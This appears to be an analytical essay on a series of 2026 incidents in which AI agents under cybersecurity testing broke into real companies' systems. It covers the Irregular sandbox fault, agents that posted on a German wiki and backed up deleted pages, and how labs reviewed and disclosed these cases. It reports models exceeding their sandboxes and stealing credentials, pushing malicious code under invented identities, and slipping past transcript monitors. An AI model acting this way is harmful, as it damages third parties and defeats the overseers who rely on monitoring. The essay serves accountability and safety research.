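| METR | None found | – | 31 August | METR | "Initial scan", not described | Not given |
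| Google | May | End of July | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal, then Google | Notice from Irregular | Not given |

xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and the Chinese developers are not in the table. Their absence is no sign that their models attacked anyone, or that they failed to look, since Anthropic had not asked for a reply.

On 4 August OpenAI (2026) reported incidents in tests that two outside organisations had run on its models. Irregular had told OpenAI on 29 July about a hacking task whose fictional target shared its name with a real website. The model got into the real site through a basic weakness, then found and used credentials to operate it. OpenAI took these facts from Irregular's investigation and did not say when the break-in happened, which model was responsible or how many runs anyone had checked. It promised to review how it agrees limits with outside testers and how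 they report problems, but announced no search for similar cases.

The other organisation was AISI, whose security staff noticed on 28 July that data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They went through all 122 runs of the test, which involved seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not sanctioned. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

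AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. Its figures are therefore hard to compare with Anthropic's. About one in 12 AISI runs involved an unsanctioned action, while one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic searched involved a break-in. But AISI's count included failed attempts, and all its agents could use the internet, whereas Anthropic counted only break-ins, among runs in which Claude might have been able to get online.

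An alarm led AISI to find this activity two days before Anthropic issued its invitation. AISI has since begun to audit its past evaluations for similar behaviour, as Anthropic wanted, but its own incident was reason enough to do so. AISI's agents began misbehaving on 25 July, four days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack and two days after Anthropic stopped its own cyber evaluations. This is less encouraging for supporters of disclosure, because AISI was still giving agents open internet access after OpenAI's announcement. AISI later admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved.

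METR is the most likely case of an organisation that searched its records after the invitation without a specific incident to investigate. On 31 August, METR (2026) wrote that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. The statement was a short note at the top of a post about human attackers who had targeted METR itself. METR did not say how many runs it had scanned or why. Its staff had been investigating the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices, with a first stay in late July and further visits on 5–6 and 15–16 August, according to METR's report on that investigation (2026). That work was probably enough to make them think of checking METR's own records, even without the invitation.

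Anthropic also kept searching, and said in its post of 31 August that it had run automated monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models, including tests unrelated to hacking. It found several faults in how it had set up sandboxes that models had used, but none of these cases led to a break-in outside the sandbox. Anthropic did not say how many of these near-misses there were.

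### Two companies that spoke after the press did

On 5 August Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reported for The Information that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed a breach later the same day, according to Reuters material in The News. (Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, puts both events on 6 August, but SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) gives the earlier date, as does a letter to Meta from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026).)

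Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said its model had exploited a weakness in another company's service, much as other labs' models had. Meta did not name the model. A spokesperson told Osmonbekov that Meta was still investigating and would publish a "full retrospective" once it had all the facts.

The order of events does not prove that Meta meant to hide the breach, because Meta may have been preparing an announcement when The Information reported it. Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on 27 July. If that was how Irregular first learned of it, Meta had known for at most nine days when it confirmed the story, and OpenAI had taken six days to publish.

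Google stayed silent for much longer. Irregular told Google at the end of July that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google confirmed this about seven weeks later, on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported it. On 6 August, about a week after Google learned of the break-ins, Simon Willison, a programmer keeping a public log of such incidents, joked that Gemini needed to "catch up" with the other labs' models.

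In one of the three cases, Gemini was looking for a fictional company with the same name as a real one, and it guessed a password to the real company's service. In the other two, it searched the web for the company's name, found other companies' credentials in public code repositories, and used them to get in, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. Google said it had notified the authorities and made sure the three companies knew.

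Google said it had not gone public because the model had done no damage and had stopped each time it identified the company as real. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Google thought its safety checks had worked as intended.

That is a generous reading. Gemini stopped only after it had entered a real company's systems, and Google heard about it from a supplier about two to three months later. Anthropic's third incident, in which the model also stopped by itself, was very similar, and Anthropic published it. ETV Bharat says that Claude, unlike Gemini, did not stop, but this is true of only some of Anthropic's models.

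Google's account would also have been useful in August, when researchers were trying to work out whether newer models stop once they identify a target as real. Google knew of three cases in which it says its model did. The evidence was favourable to Google, so embarrassment alone may not explain the silence. The company seems to have thought that a break-in without damage wasn't newsworthy. Other labs may well apply the same standard, in which case the public would learn of such incidents only if somebody told a journalist.

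### How the warning passed through Irregular

Anthropic contacted Irregular on Monday 27 July, and OpenAI had received notice by Wednesday. A spokesperson for Irregular later said the firm had told all the affected labs in late July. Irregular wrote that it had worked on the issue with one of its customers, then disabled the affected test and reviewed all the relevant logs. It did not name the customer, but the dates fit Anthropic.

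The episode shows the benefit of telling a shared supplier first. Anthropic could search only its own runs, but Irregular had records from tests for several labs and could see which of those labs had the same problem. Irregular also says it fixed the fault before Anthropic published anything.

Irregular was much less forthcoming in public. On 7 August it declined to tell Martin whether any other clients were affected, although it had already told Google. It then published its account of the incidents, which was online by 16 August. The summary says that Irregular had waited for "public comments from all relevant customers", but Google did not comment until a month later. Further down, the post says more cautiously that the timing had allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish their own disclosures, which fits what happened.

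Irregular could have kept Google's name private without implying that every affected client had already spoken publicly. A reader who trusted the summary in August would have concluded that the list of affected clients was complete.

### Private notice or public invitation

If Anthropic's public request prompted the other labs to search, they would have started after 30 July and checked their own tests as well as those of several vendors. They would probably have found some incidents unrelated to Irregular. If they were instead acting on a private warning from Irregular, they would have known about the incidents by the end of July, reported only those in Irregular's tests and relied on Irregular for the facts.

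OpenAI's disclosure of the Irregular case is consistent with the private warning in every respect, and so is Google's, as far as the press has reported it. Meta's incident also happened in Irregular's environment, but the only evidence of when Meta heard about it is Irregular's general statement about late July. None of the three companies has publicly credited the invitation.

The order of events is less certain for Meta and Google than for OpenAI. "Late July" could mean 28 July, before Anthropic's post, or 31 July, after it. Either company might also have begun its own search before Irregular contacted it. They could clear this up by publishing the dates when Irregular contacted them and when they began any search of their own. For now, Irregular's notice is enough to explain how they knew, even without the invitation.

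OpenAI searched its own records that summer and found the Medicare breach in August. But it had begun that review after its own attack on Hugging Face, which gave it a better reason to look than a competitor's request would have.

Anthropic says it began its review because of OpenAI's public announcement of 21 July. Irregular later warned other labs, and told OpenAI about another break-in by OpenAI's own models. Those warnings apparently followed from Anthropic's review, which led it to alert Irregular. If so, OpenAI's disclosure helped it learn of the other break-in within eight days.

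This chain holds only if Irregular would not have found the problem without Anthropic's call. The Hugging Face attack was well known by then, and a firm that tests hacking ability might have checked its logs anyway. The Irish Times reports only that Irregular informed Google after the Hugging Face attack was discovered. It also mistakenly lists that attack among the incidents involving Irregular, but OpenAI says the attack was separate from them.

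The invitation could still have affected what labs chose to publish. OpenAI published its Irregular case five days after Anthropic asked other labs to look, and the request may have made silence more awkward. However, Anthropic's post also named Irregular as the testing firm, and OpenAI would have known that journalists could now ask who else used it. That gave OpenAI a strong reason to disclose the case before anyone asked, even without an invitation.

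Google is the best test of whether the request had any effect by itself. It had received the same invitation as the other labs, knew that its own model had broken into three companies, and had seen three competitors admit to similar incidents, but it said nothing until a newspaper had the story. Political pressure doesn't seem to have persuaded it to disclose either. Two days after Meta's confirmation, a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office questioned Meta's safeguards, monitoring and decisions to test with weaker protections. Google kept quiet for another six weeks, and may have taken the letter as a reason to do so.

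Anthropic has more influence over the organisations that test its models than over competitors, because a testing firm that wants its business has good reason to agree to its requests. In its August post, Anthropic said it had asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to sealing the sandbox and verifying this before each evaluation, checking that the task can be solved, telling the model what is out of bounds, and monitoring it as it works. These practices apply to future tests and do not include a search of old ones, so Anthropic missed a chance to get the review it had asked rival labs to make.

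### One fault or several

In September Irregular confirmed that the breaches at all four labs were part of the same issue. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that this matters because one supplier misconfiguring one environment would be a story about how labs manage their suppliers, whereas four labs separately losing control of a model would be a story about how capable the models are.

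The incident dates don't settle how much the cases have in common. Anthropic's earliest incidents were in April and Google's were in May, while OpenAI and Meta gave no dates. Constantin puts all the incidents in May, which cannot be right for Anthropic's earliest ones. A single fault could have lasted from April into May, or Irregular could have made the same mistake more than once. Irregular is in the best position to know when the connection was open, but it hasn't published those dates.

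The scenarios differ more clearly. Irregular wrote that the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario", in which a model helps a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. The engineers had checked the fictional company's name but missed a little-known real website that used it. This account matches Anthropic's first incident and seems to match OpenAI's case and one of Google's. It does not match Anthropic's other two incidents, since Anthropic said that each of its three involved a different fictional scenario. The incidents therefore share an open internet connection at one vendor, but they probably did not all come from the same test.

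Some of the incidents also share a victim. Irregular wrote that different models had attacked the same real site and that the incident involved "a few" of Irregular's customers. The labs reported eight victims in total: three for Anthropic, three for Google and one each for OpenAI and Meta. If the cases involving a shared name at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all attacks on that one site, the total falls to six. If Meta's model attacked it too, the total is five. Counting incidents by adding up press releases therefore overstates how widespread the problem was and hides the fact that several companies' models attacked the same site.

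Constantin's distinction is right about containment, because one supplier's open connection is much weaker evidence of carelessness across the industry than four separate escapes would be. The labs are still partly responsible, since a client can check a supplier's environment before using it, as Anthropic conceded. According to the available accounts, OpenAI and Google found out only when Irregular told them.

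The shared vendor makes the incidents more informative about the models, because four unrelated accidents would have involved different obstacles and been hard to compare. Models from several developers were given what appears to have been the same task, with the same open connection, and in a few runs they attacked the same real website. Irregular says the models' instructions gave the addresses of the simulated target and did not tell them to attack the real one. The behaviour is therefore unlikely to come from one developer's training alone.

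Irregular argues that the main incident shows little about any particular model, because the website was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken in. That is a fair point about hacking skill, but it doesn't address why the models tried to break in, or why some stopped and others carried on. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. If it published the number of runs and attacks for each model, outsiders could see whether Gemini was more restrained than Claude or just had fewer chances to do harm.

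### Searches that nobody at a lab requested

Transluce, an outside research lab that studies AI systems, found some incidents by examining thousands of requests that people and programs had sent to urlquery.net, a public service for checking web addresses. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports that the lab found agents probing for weaknesses at a university's digital library in New Mexico and at Data USA, a source of public statistics. The agents had been trying to fetch a photograph and some education data, and turned to hacking techniques when ordinary requests failed. Transluce found no sign that they succeeded. Its earliest evidence of agent activity dates from 6 March, four months before the Hugging Face attack.

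On 28 September Transluce also told the Canadian government about crude hacking attempts against Library and Archives Canada in May and June. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), the attempts resembled activity that Transluce had linked to OpenAI's agents, but Transluce could not confidently attribute them to the company. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings.

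The clearest case of a public report prompting another organisation to investigate involves a potential victim, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. After researchers showed that OpenAI's agents were using other organisations' wikis as message boards, the foundation investigated whether the agents had affected its own sites. Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, quotes its findings that the agents had edited pages, sent heavy traffic and tried unsuccessfully to exploit a public note-taking tool. The foundation could run this search because the earlier report had described what the agents did and where.

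Wikimedia and Transluce could search without a lab's permission, but they could find only agents that had left traces on systems they could see. They could not have found the break-ins at the two Anthropic victims that had noticed nothing, because those traces were in Anthropic's and Irregular's records and in the logs of organisations that had no reason to check them.

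## Whether a lab's review of itself can be relied on

Most of what anyone knows about the break-ins comes from the labs' reviews of their own records. Anthropic's review is the best documented, partly because the company later found and published what it had missed.

In August, while assembling transcripts for METR's planned investigation of the July incidents, Anthropic's staff found a batch that the July search had left out, even though Claude also had internet access in those runs. They scanned the batch and found a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

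### The break-in from January

According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the model disabled its target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test left it no way to quit. It then reached the internet by the same route as a model in one of the July incidents and got into an outside organisation's system. It collected passwords, changed account settings to make the system easier to reach, and read one person's private information. It stopped only when it ran out of computing budget.

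Anthropic is less worried about this incident than about the other three, largely because the model repeatedly tried to give up, but the organisation whose passwords the model took may disagree.

Other labs can learn two things from this incident that they could not have learned from the July post. A task that was solvable when a tester checked it can become impossible, because the model can break its own target while working. A model also needs a way to end a task when it tries to stop. The incident's date shows that the route to the internet had been open, at least some of the time, for three months longer than readers of the July post would have thought, since that post put the earliest incident in April.

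As far as Anthropic's accounts show, no victim or testing partner had spotted any of the four break-ins before Anthropic did. That counts strongly in favour of self-review. An outside investigator would not have known to ask for these records if the company had not searched first. But the fourth incident came to light only because METR was about to read the files. METR had not found anything yet, but having to hand over a complete set seems to have made Anthropic check whether it had one.

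### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure and to Claude mistaking real systems for simulated ones. By September, it thought its models had also shown biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action) and recklessness (pursuing a task even when this could cause harm).

Anthropic changed its view in large part because of experiments on the transcripts, especially those on the run in which Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI. If the model had attacked because it mistook the internet for a simulation, signs that the internet was real should have made it stop. Anthropic tested this by resampling. Researchers cut the transcript off just before the model committed to its plan, edited the latest evidence it had seen, and had it continue from there repeatedly to see how often it did the same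 thing. When the signs of a real system were clearer, the share of continuations in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead with actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of continuations, the same as before.

Researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the run separately and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be evidence of a real system. The model could evidently recognise the signs, but during the run it clearly concluded that the system was real in only about 1% of its steps.

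These results don't prove that Mythos 5 knew it was attacking real systems. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and a model that writes that a target might be real may still think a simulation is more likely. When researchers inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model didn't upload the package by the original route in any continuation, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do it. So the false briefing still explains part of what happened. Anthropic maintains that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

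The September work also cast doubt on the most hopeful point in the July post, that an internal research model had stopped once it recognised a real target. When researchers resampled that part of the transcript, the model kept attacking in most of the continuations. Anthropic now thinks the original stop may have been luck.

Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and attributed the mistake to its wish to disclose quickly. Other labs got a quick account with the wrong emphasis, then a better one six weeks later. That seems a reasonable tradeoff if the lab returns to the question, though nothing obliged Anthropic to do so. The second account is more believable because it is less flattering, but it still comes from Anthropic, which used Claude models to grade many of the results and could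 not check all the grades by hand.

### Three ways to miss an incident

A review can miss an incident because nobody searched the records that contain it (a failure of coverage) or because reviewers searched the right records but didn't recognise the incident (a failure of recall). Reviewers may also find an incident and decide that it isn't worth reporting, which is a failure of classification if people outside the company needed to know.

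Suppose that a lab's models have caused 100 incidents, that its search covers the records of 80 of them, and that reviewers recognise 90% of the incidents in the records they search. They will find

0.80 × 0.90 × 100 = 72 incidents.

Of the 28 they miss, 20 are in records that nobody opened and eight are in records that somebody read. Reviewers who caught everything in the records they opened would find only 80, while the current reviewers would find 90 if they read the complete set of records. If the lab then judges a quarter of the 72 it found too minor to publish, the public will hear of 54.

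Coverage in this calculation means the share of incidents, not of records. A lab could search 99% of its transcripts and still miss most of its incidents if the remaining 1% came from the only vendor with an open connection.

Anthropic's July search missed the fourth incident because it skipped the whole batch of runs containing it. Staff recognised the break-in once they scanned that batch. The 141,006 runs in the July post therefore did not include every relevant run. To correct the July rate, readers would need the size of the missing batch, which Anthropic's summary of the episode omits.

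Recall is harder to judge, because a lab can't easily count what its reviewers failed to recognise. Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring give some cause for concern. One monitor uses a Claude model to check finished transcripts for sabotage and unusual recklessness. When Anthropic ran it on the PyPI transcript, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

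Simply hiding the reasoning from monitors could cause labs to miss incidents. The same monitor caught the internal research model's break-in largely because that model had noticed the harm and written about it. Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed the break-in without the reasoning. A careful search would have to read each transcript both with and without the reasoning.

Reviewers who took a different shortcut, searching for runs in which Claude debated whether the internet was real, as Mythos 5 had, could have missed the fourth incident. The model in that incident never described its surroundings as a simulation, and in 87% of its reasoning it treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise.

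Anthropic's later search of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents again, which is mildly reassuring about its recall. But a search that caught only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24), and Anthropic already knew about these four when it ran the search. The search also filtered for signs of internet access, which suits looking for break-ins at other companies but could miss agents that misuse a lab's internal systems, as OpenAI's agents did with the message board they improvised before the Hugging Face attack.

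### The agents on a German wiki

Anthropic's statement that its wider search found nothing else as severe depends on someone's judgment of how severe each case was. An episode at OpenAI shows how much such a judgment can matter.

In late August, the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, was searching the web for signs of unauthorised AI agents when it found DSEwiki, a wiki for German programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. It now held roughly 17,000 posts by agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents had first managed to post there on 24 May. They shared answers to timed research tasks and ways around the restrictions on them. When a human moderator began deleting the pages, the agents made backups.

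About half the agents used names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Visitors from OpenAI's network began browsing the site on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day, apart from what Willison describes as one last flurry on 1 and 2 July. The researchers took this as a sign that OpenAI's staff had discovered the agents and shut them down.

OpenAI said nothing publicly until Reuters ran the story on 4 September. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter) cites two people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. On their account, the officials learned of it after the visits in June. Both dates could be right if the staff who stopped the agents did not tell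 senior officials until the summer, but OpenAI did not say in its statement when it had learned about it.

OpenAI explained that it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question", to be discussed in research publications and the documents that accompany new models. It put the Hugging Face attack through the normal process for security incidents because the attack had affected the security of two companies. It did not do the same for the wiki, which it regarded as another example of behaviour it had already described in its research.

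This distinction has some merit. Anyone could edit DSEwiki, so the agents didn't need a stolen password to post there, and a company that treated every odd action by a model as a security incident would soon have more incidents than it could investigate. OpenAI also disagreed with Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, who viewed some of the agents' attempts to tamper with the site as hacking.

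But OpenAI was judging the episode from its own position. *Deviant Machines*, a study of this summer's incidents (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), points out that when a developer treats a departure from the rules as acceptable, this shows the developer's attitude, not whether the people affected would accept it. The moderator who was deleting posts in June, for example, had not agreed to host an experiment.

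The classification may also have done practical harm. Less than a week after the wiki editing stopped, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue despite the alert about the agents' other message board. Nobody has shown that those staff knew about the wiki. If OpenAI had recorded the wiki episode as an incident and circulated a warning, its on-call staff and other labs would have had a better chance of recognising the pattern.

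Seetharaman and Satter also report, citing four people familiar with the matter, that some of OpenAI's investigators wanted to look more closely at the wider pattern of agent activity and met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. Outsiders can't settle this dispute, but it illustrates a weakness of self-review. The people who decide how far to look may work for the people who would have to explain the results, and better search methods can't fix that.

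### What outsiders can count

After the Nightingale report, volunteers gathered on a chat server called Swarmchasers to look for more sites. By 10 September they said they had traced likely agent activity to at least 14, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most finds were a handful of posts, and many had not been independently confirmed. The volunteers usually couldn't tell which company was running the agents. Fortune (2026) described the agents on the newly found sites only as "seemingly built by OpenAI".

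Transluce's evidence goes back further, to about 11 weeks before the first successful post on the German wiki. Lemieux and Abouzeid, who cite what is probably the same work, distinguish evidence that an agent did something from evidence about why. Outsiders can often provide evidence of what an agent did, but they would need the transcripts to provide evidence of why.

Comparing the two kinds of record could show how complete a lab's search was. Suppose a lab's review finds 30 incidents and outsiders working separately find ten, six of which are also on the lab's list. The lab has found 60% of the outsiders' incidents. If that proportion holds for the rest, the true total is about 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50, and the lab has missed about 20. The estimate would be rough, because incidents that leave public traces may also be the easiest for a lab to find. Nobody can make it until labs publish lists that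 outsiders can compare with their own.

In late September, Axios reported a far larger number of incidents. Mother Jones's summary of the story said that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands in which their models had bypassed monitors and guardrails. Most came from internal safety tests that allow for such behaviour, not from break-ins at other companies. Axios's sources said that most of the results were not public and that they knew of no tangible harm.

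The figure therefore can't be compared with other totals, each of which depends on what its compilers chose to count. Those totals include Anthropic's four break-ins and the 80 incidents at OpenAI that California alleges in its lawsuit, mentioned in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In May, METR documented 44 cases at the major developers in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from sandboxes and faked results.

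Even so, accurate classification matters more when the total is in the tens of thousands. If most cases are harmless, a lab is right not to publish them all. But someone at the lab, or more likely a model, has to sort them, and a small error rate would leave many serious cases classified as harmless. OpenAI had classified the German wiki case as a research example.

### Reviewers from outside

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them, and would be able to run the models involved and study the training data. None of the reviews arranged since July clearly meets that standard, but some come closer than others.

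OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research after the Hugging Face attack. The researchers reported that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Nolan reports that OpenAI set the terms. The review covered about a week and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after that week. The researchers had only a few days in the company's offices. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said the terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible.

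METR was more positive, writing that OpenAI's willingness to share broader datasets had greatly strengthened the report. David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal, told Fortune that METR's access is "entirely at OpenAI's discretion", so METR has to weigh how hard it can press a company without losing the access its work depends on.

Anthropic gave METR broader terms for its own incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic says it will give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by 4 November, eight weeks after the announcement. It published a report on Anthropic the next day, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its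 own development?* notes that this was a separate project about how much AI is accelerating the company's research.

That report is still useful evidence about self-review, because METR compared Anthropic's public statements with its private data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". So a reviewer that depends on a lab's goodwill can publish a finding the lab would not have chosen. METR had about 11 weeks of internal data, far more than OpenAI had allowed it in the summer.

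Anthropic also cut material from METR's report before publication, and METR said that this limited how precisely it could describe the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". In the same statement, printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. METR had worked under a similar rule for its risk report of May. According to METR, each company approved the non-public evidence that METR could print but had no editorial control. A company with that power can't change a conclusion, but it can remove the evidence that would persuade a sceptical reader.

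A reviewer that already has the records is in a stronger position. AISI ran the July tests itself, so it did not have to ask Anthropic what had happened in the nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions. It published an independent report on 23 October, the same day as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because the models realise they are being tested.

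The disagreement matters for anyone relying on Anthropic's results. In September, Anthropic had reproduced parts of the incidents in a simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suggested that changes in training had reduced the biased reasoning behind such actions, but was cautious about how well the results would apply to the real world. If the newer models behaved better because they had noticed the test, the improvement might disappear on a real network. A reader with only Anthropic's account would have been much less likely to take that possibility seriously.

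In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators. ITPro reports that, depending on the task, they will have access to models at different stages of training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and the researchers responsible. Apollo Research will examine whether selected models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, which had been tracing agents from outside, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish what it finds.

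The table compares these arrangements on the three points that matter most for independence.

| Review | Who pays the reviewer | Who chose the scope | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | METR takes donations, not fees; Redwood's funding not reported | OpenAI | The reviewers published a report; OpenAI's say over it not reported |
| METR on Anthropic's four incidents | As above for METR | Set by agreement, with access beyond the incident period | Not reported |
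| METR on Anthropic's research speed | As above for METR | Focused on a few key questions; who chose them not reported | METR wrote the report; Anthropic redacted it |
| AISI on its own tests | The UK government | AISI | AISI |
| OpenAI's four evaluators | Not reported | Set out by OpenAI in its announcement | Reports promised; Goodfire will publish findings |

Payment may be the smallest threat to a reviewer's independence. METR accepts no money for its evaluations, though labs give it free use of their models, including for its own research and engineering. A company can influence a reviewer more effectively by choosing what the reviewer may see, for how long, and whether it can come back. This is a reason to watch Transluce. Because it needed nobody's permission to look, it found agent activity that OpenAI had not disclosed. Access to OpenAI's tests would do more harm than good if it made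 Transluce less willing to publish what it finds outside them.

OpenAI's agreements should help with recall, since Apollo and METR will both examine whether the company's monitoring catches what it should. ITPro doesn't mention evaluators searching old records or checking the cases that OpenAI has decided not to report. The wiki episode was a failure in that kind of decision, and an outsider could check such decisions without reading every case. If an evaluator randomly sampled 300 cases that a lab had dismissed as minor and found none that was serious, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the dismissed cases were serious. If the lab had dismissed 30,000 cases, up to 300 could still be serious, so a cautious evaluator would want a larger sample. The evaluator would also have to draw the sample itself.

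## Whether disclosure puts a lab at a disadvantage

A lab that searches its records and publishes what it finds gives critics, competitors and lawyers more to use against it than a lab that never looks. The day after Anthropic's July post, Gallagher, Manson and Robertson collected reactions from security specialists for Bloomberg. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, expected many of his colleagues to see "sloppy" work. Jake Williams, a former hacker for the NSA, called the breaches negligence. The criticism was directed at OpenAI and Anthropic, the only labs that had disclosed incidents. Google's model had broken into three companies in May, but Google drew no criticism for it because the public didn't know.

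### Why silence can pay

Suppose two labs have each had an incident and must decide whether to publish an account of it. Publishing does a lab 3 arbitrary units of harm, through bad press, legal risk and lost trade secrets, and gives its rival lessons worth 5 units.

| | Lab B publishes | Lab B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A publishes** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −3, B gets 5 |
| **Lab A stays silent** | A gets 5, B gets −3 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

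These payoffs form what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Lab A does better by staying silent whatever Lab B does. If B publishes, silence gives A 5 instead of 2. If B stays silent, silence gives A 0 instead of −3. The same is true for B, so both stay silent and get 0, although each would get 2 if both published.

The example assumes that a lab can keep an incident secret. If a hidden incident comes out with probability p, and the lab loses 10 when it does, then staying silent means an average loss of 10p. Publishing still means a loss of 3, so it is the better choice when p is greater than 0.3. The rival's choice doesn't affect this threshold, because the lessons a lab receives don't depend on what it publishes.

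Some hidden incidents come out anyway. Journalists exposed Google's break-ins, and outside researchers found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki. But nobody can use these cases to estimate p, the probability that a hidden incident comes out, because the incidents that stayed hidden are missing from the count. The probability must also vary a great deal. It is high when a victim or a testing firm already knows about the incident. It is low when the only traces are in the lab's own files, so labs have the least reason to publish the incidents that only they could reveal.

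A lab that is found out loses the 3 it would have lost by publishing, plus 7 for having hidden the incident. Suppose regulators start to punish incidents more severely, so that the loss from publishing rises from 3 to 6, but don't change the penalty for hiding them. The lab then loses 6 if it publishes and 13 if it is found out, so publishing is the better choice only when p is greater than 6/13, or about 0.46. Tougher penalties for incidents make silence more attractive unless the penalties for concealment rise too. With no penalty for concealment, a lab would never gain by coming forward first.

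Labs deal with each other repeatedly, which can help. Suppose each lab has something to report every year and publishes only as long as the other has done so. A lab that goes silent gets 5 this year and nothing afterwards, while a lab that keeps publishing gets 2 every year. If δ is the weight a lab gives to next year compared with this year, publishing pays when

2 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 0.6.

A company that expects to be in business for years can easily meet that condition. But each lab also has to notice when the other stops publishing, and a competitor can't easily distinguish a lab that is hiding an incident from one that had none to disclose. If each lab notices only half the time, δ must be at least 0.75, and if it notices one time in five, about 0.88.

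A law can solve the problem by fining either lab for hiding an incident. Silence saves a lab 3, so if the regulator discovers one in five hidden incidents, the fine has to be more than 15. Both labs should welcome such a law, since it would move them from 0 to 2. This may partly explain why OpenAI, which lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025, said in August 2026 that the law should go further (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also noted that this position could help OpenAI show regulators and investors that it supported safe development after the Hugging Face attack. The law would also have to cover the right events. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

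### What outsiders read into silence

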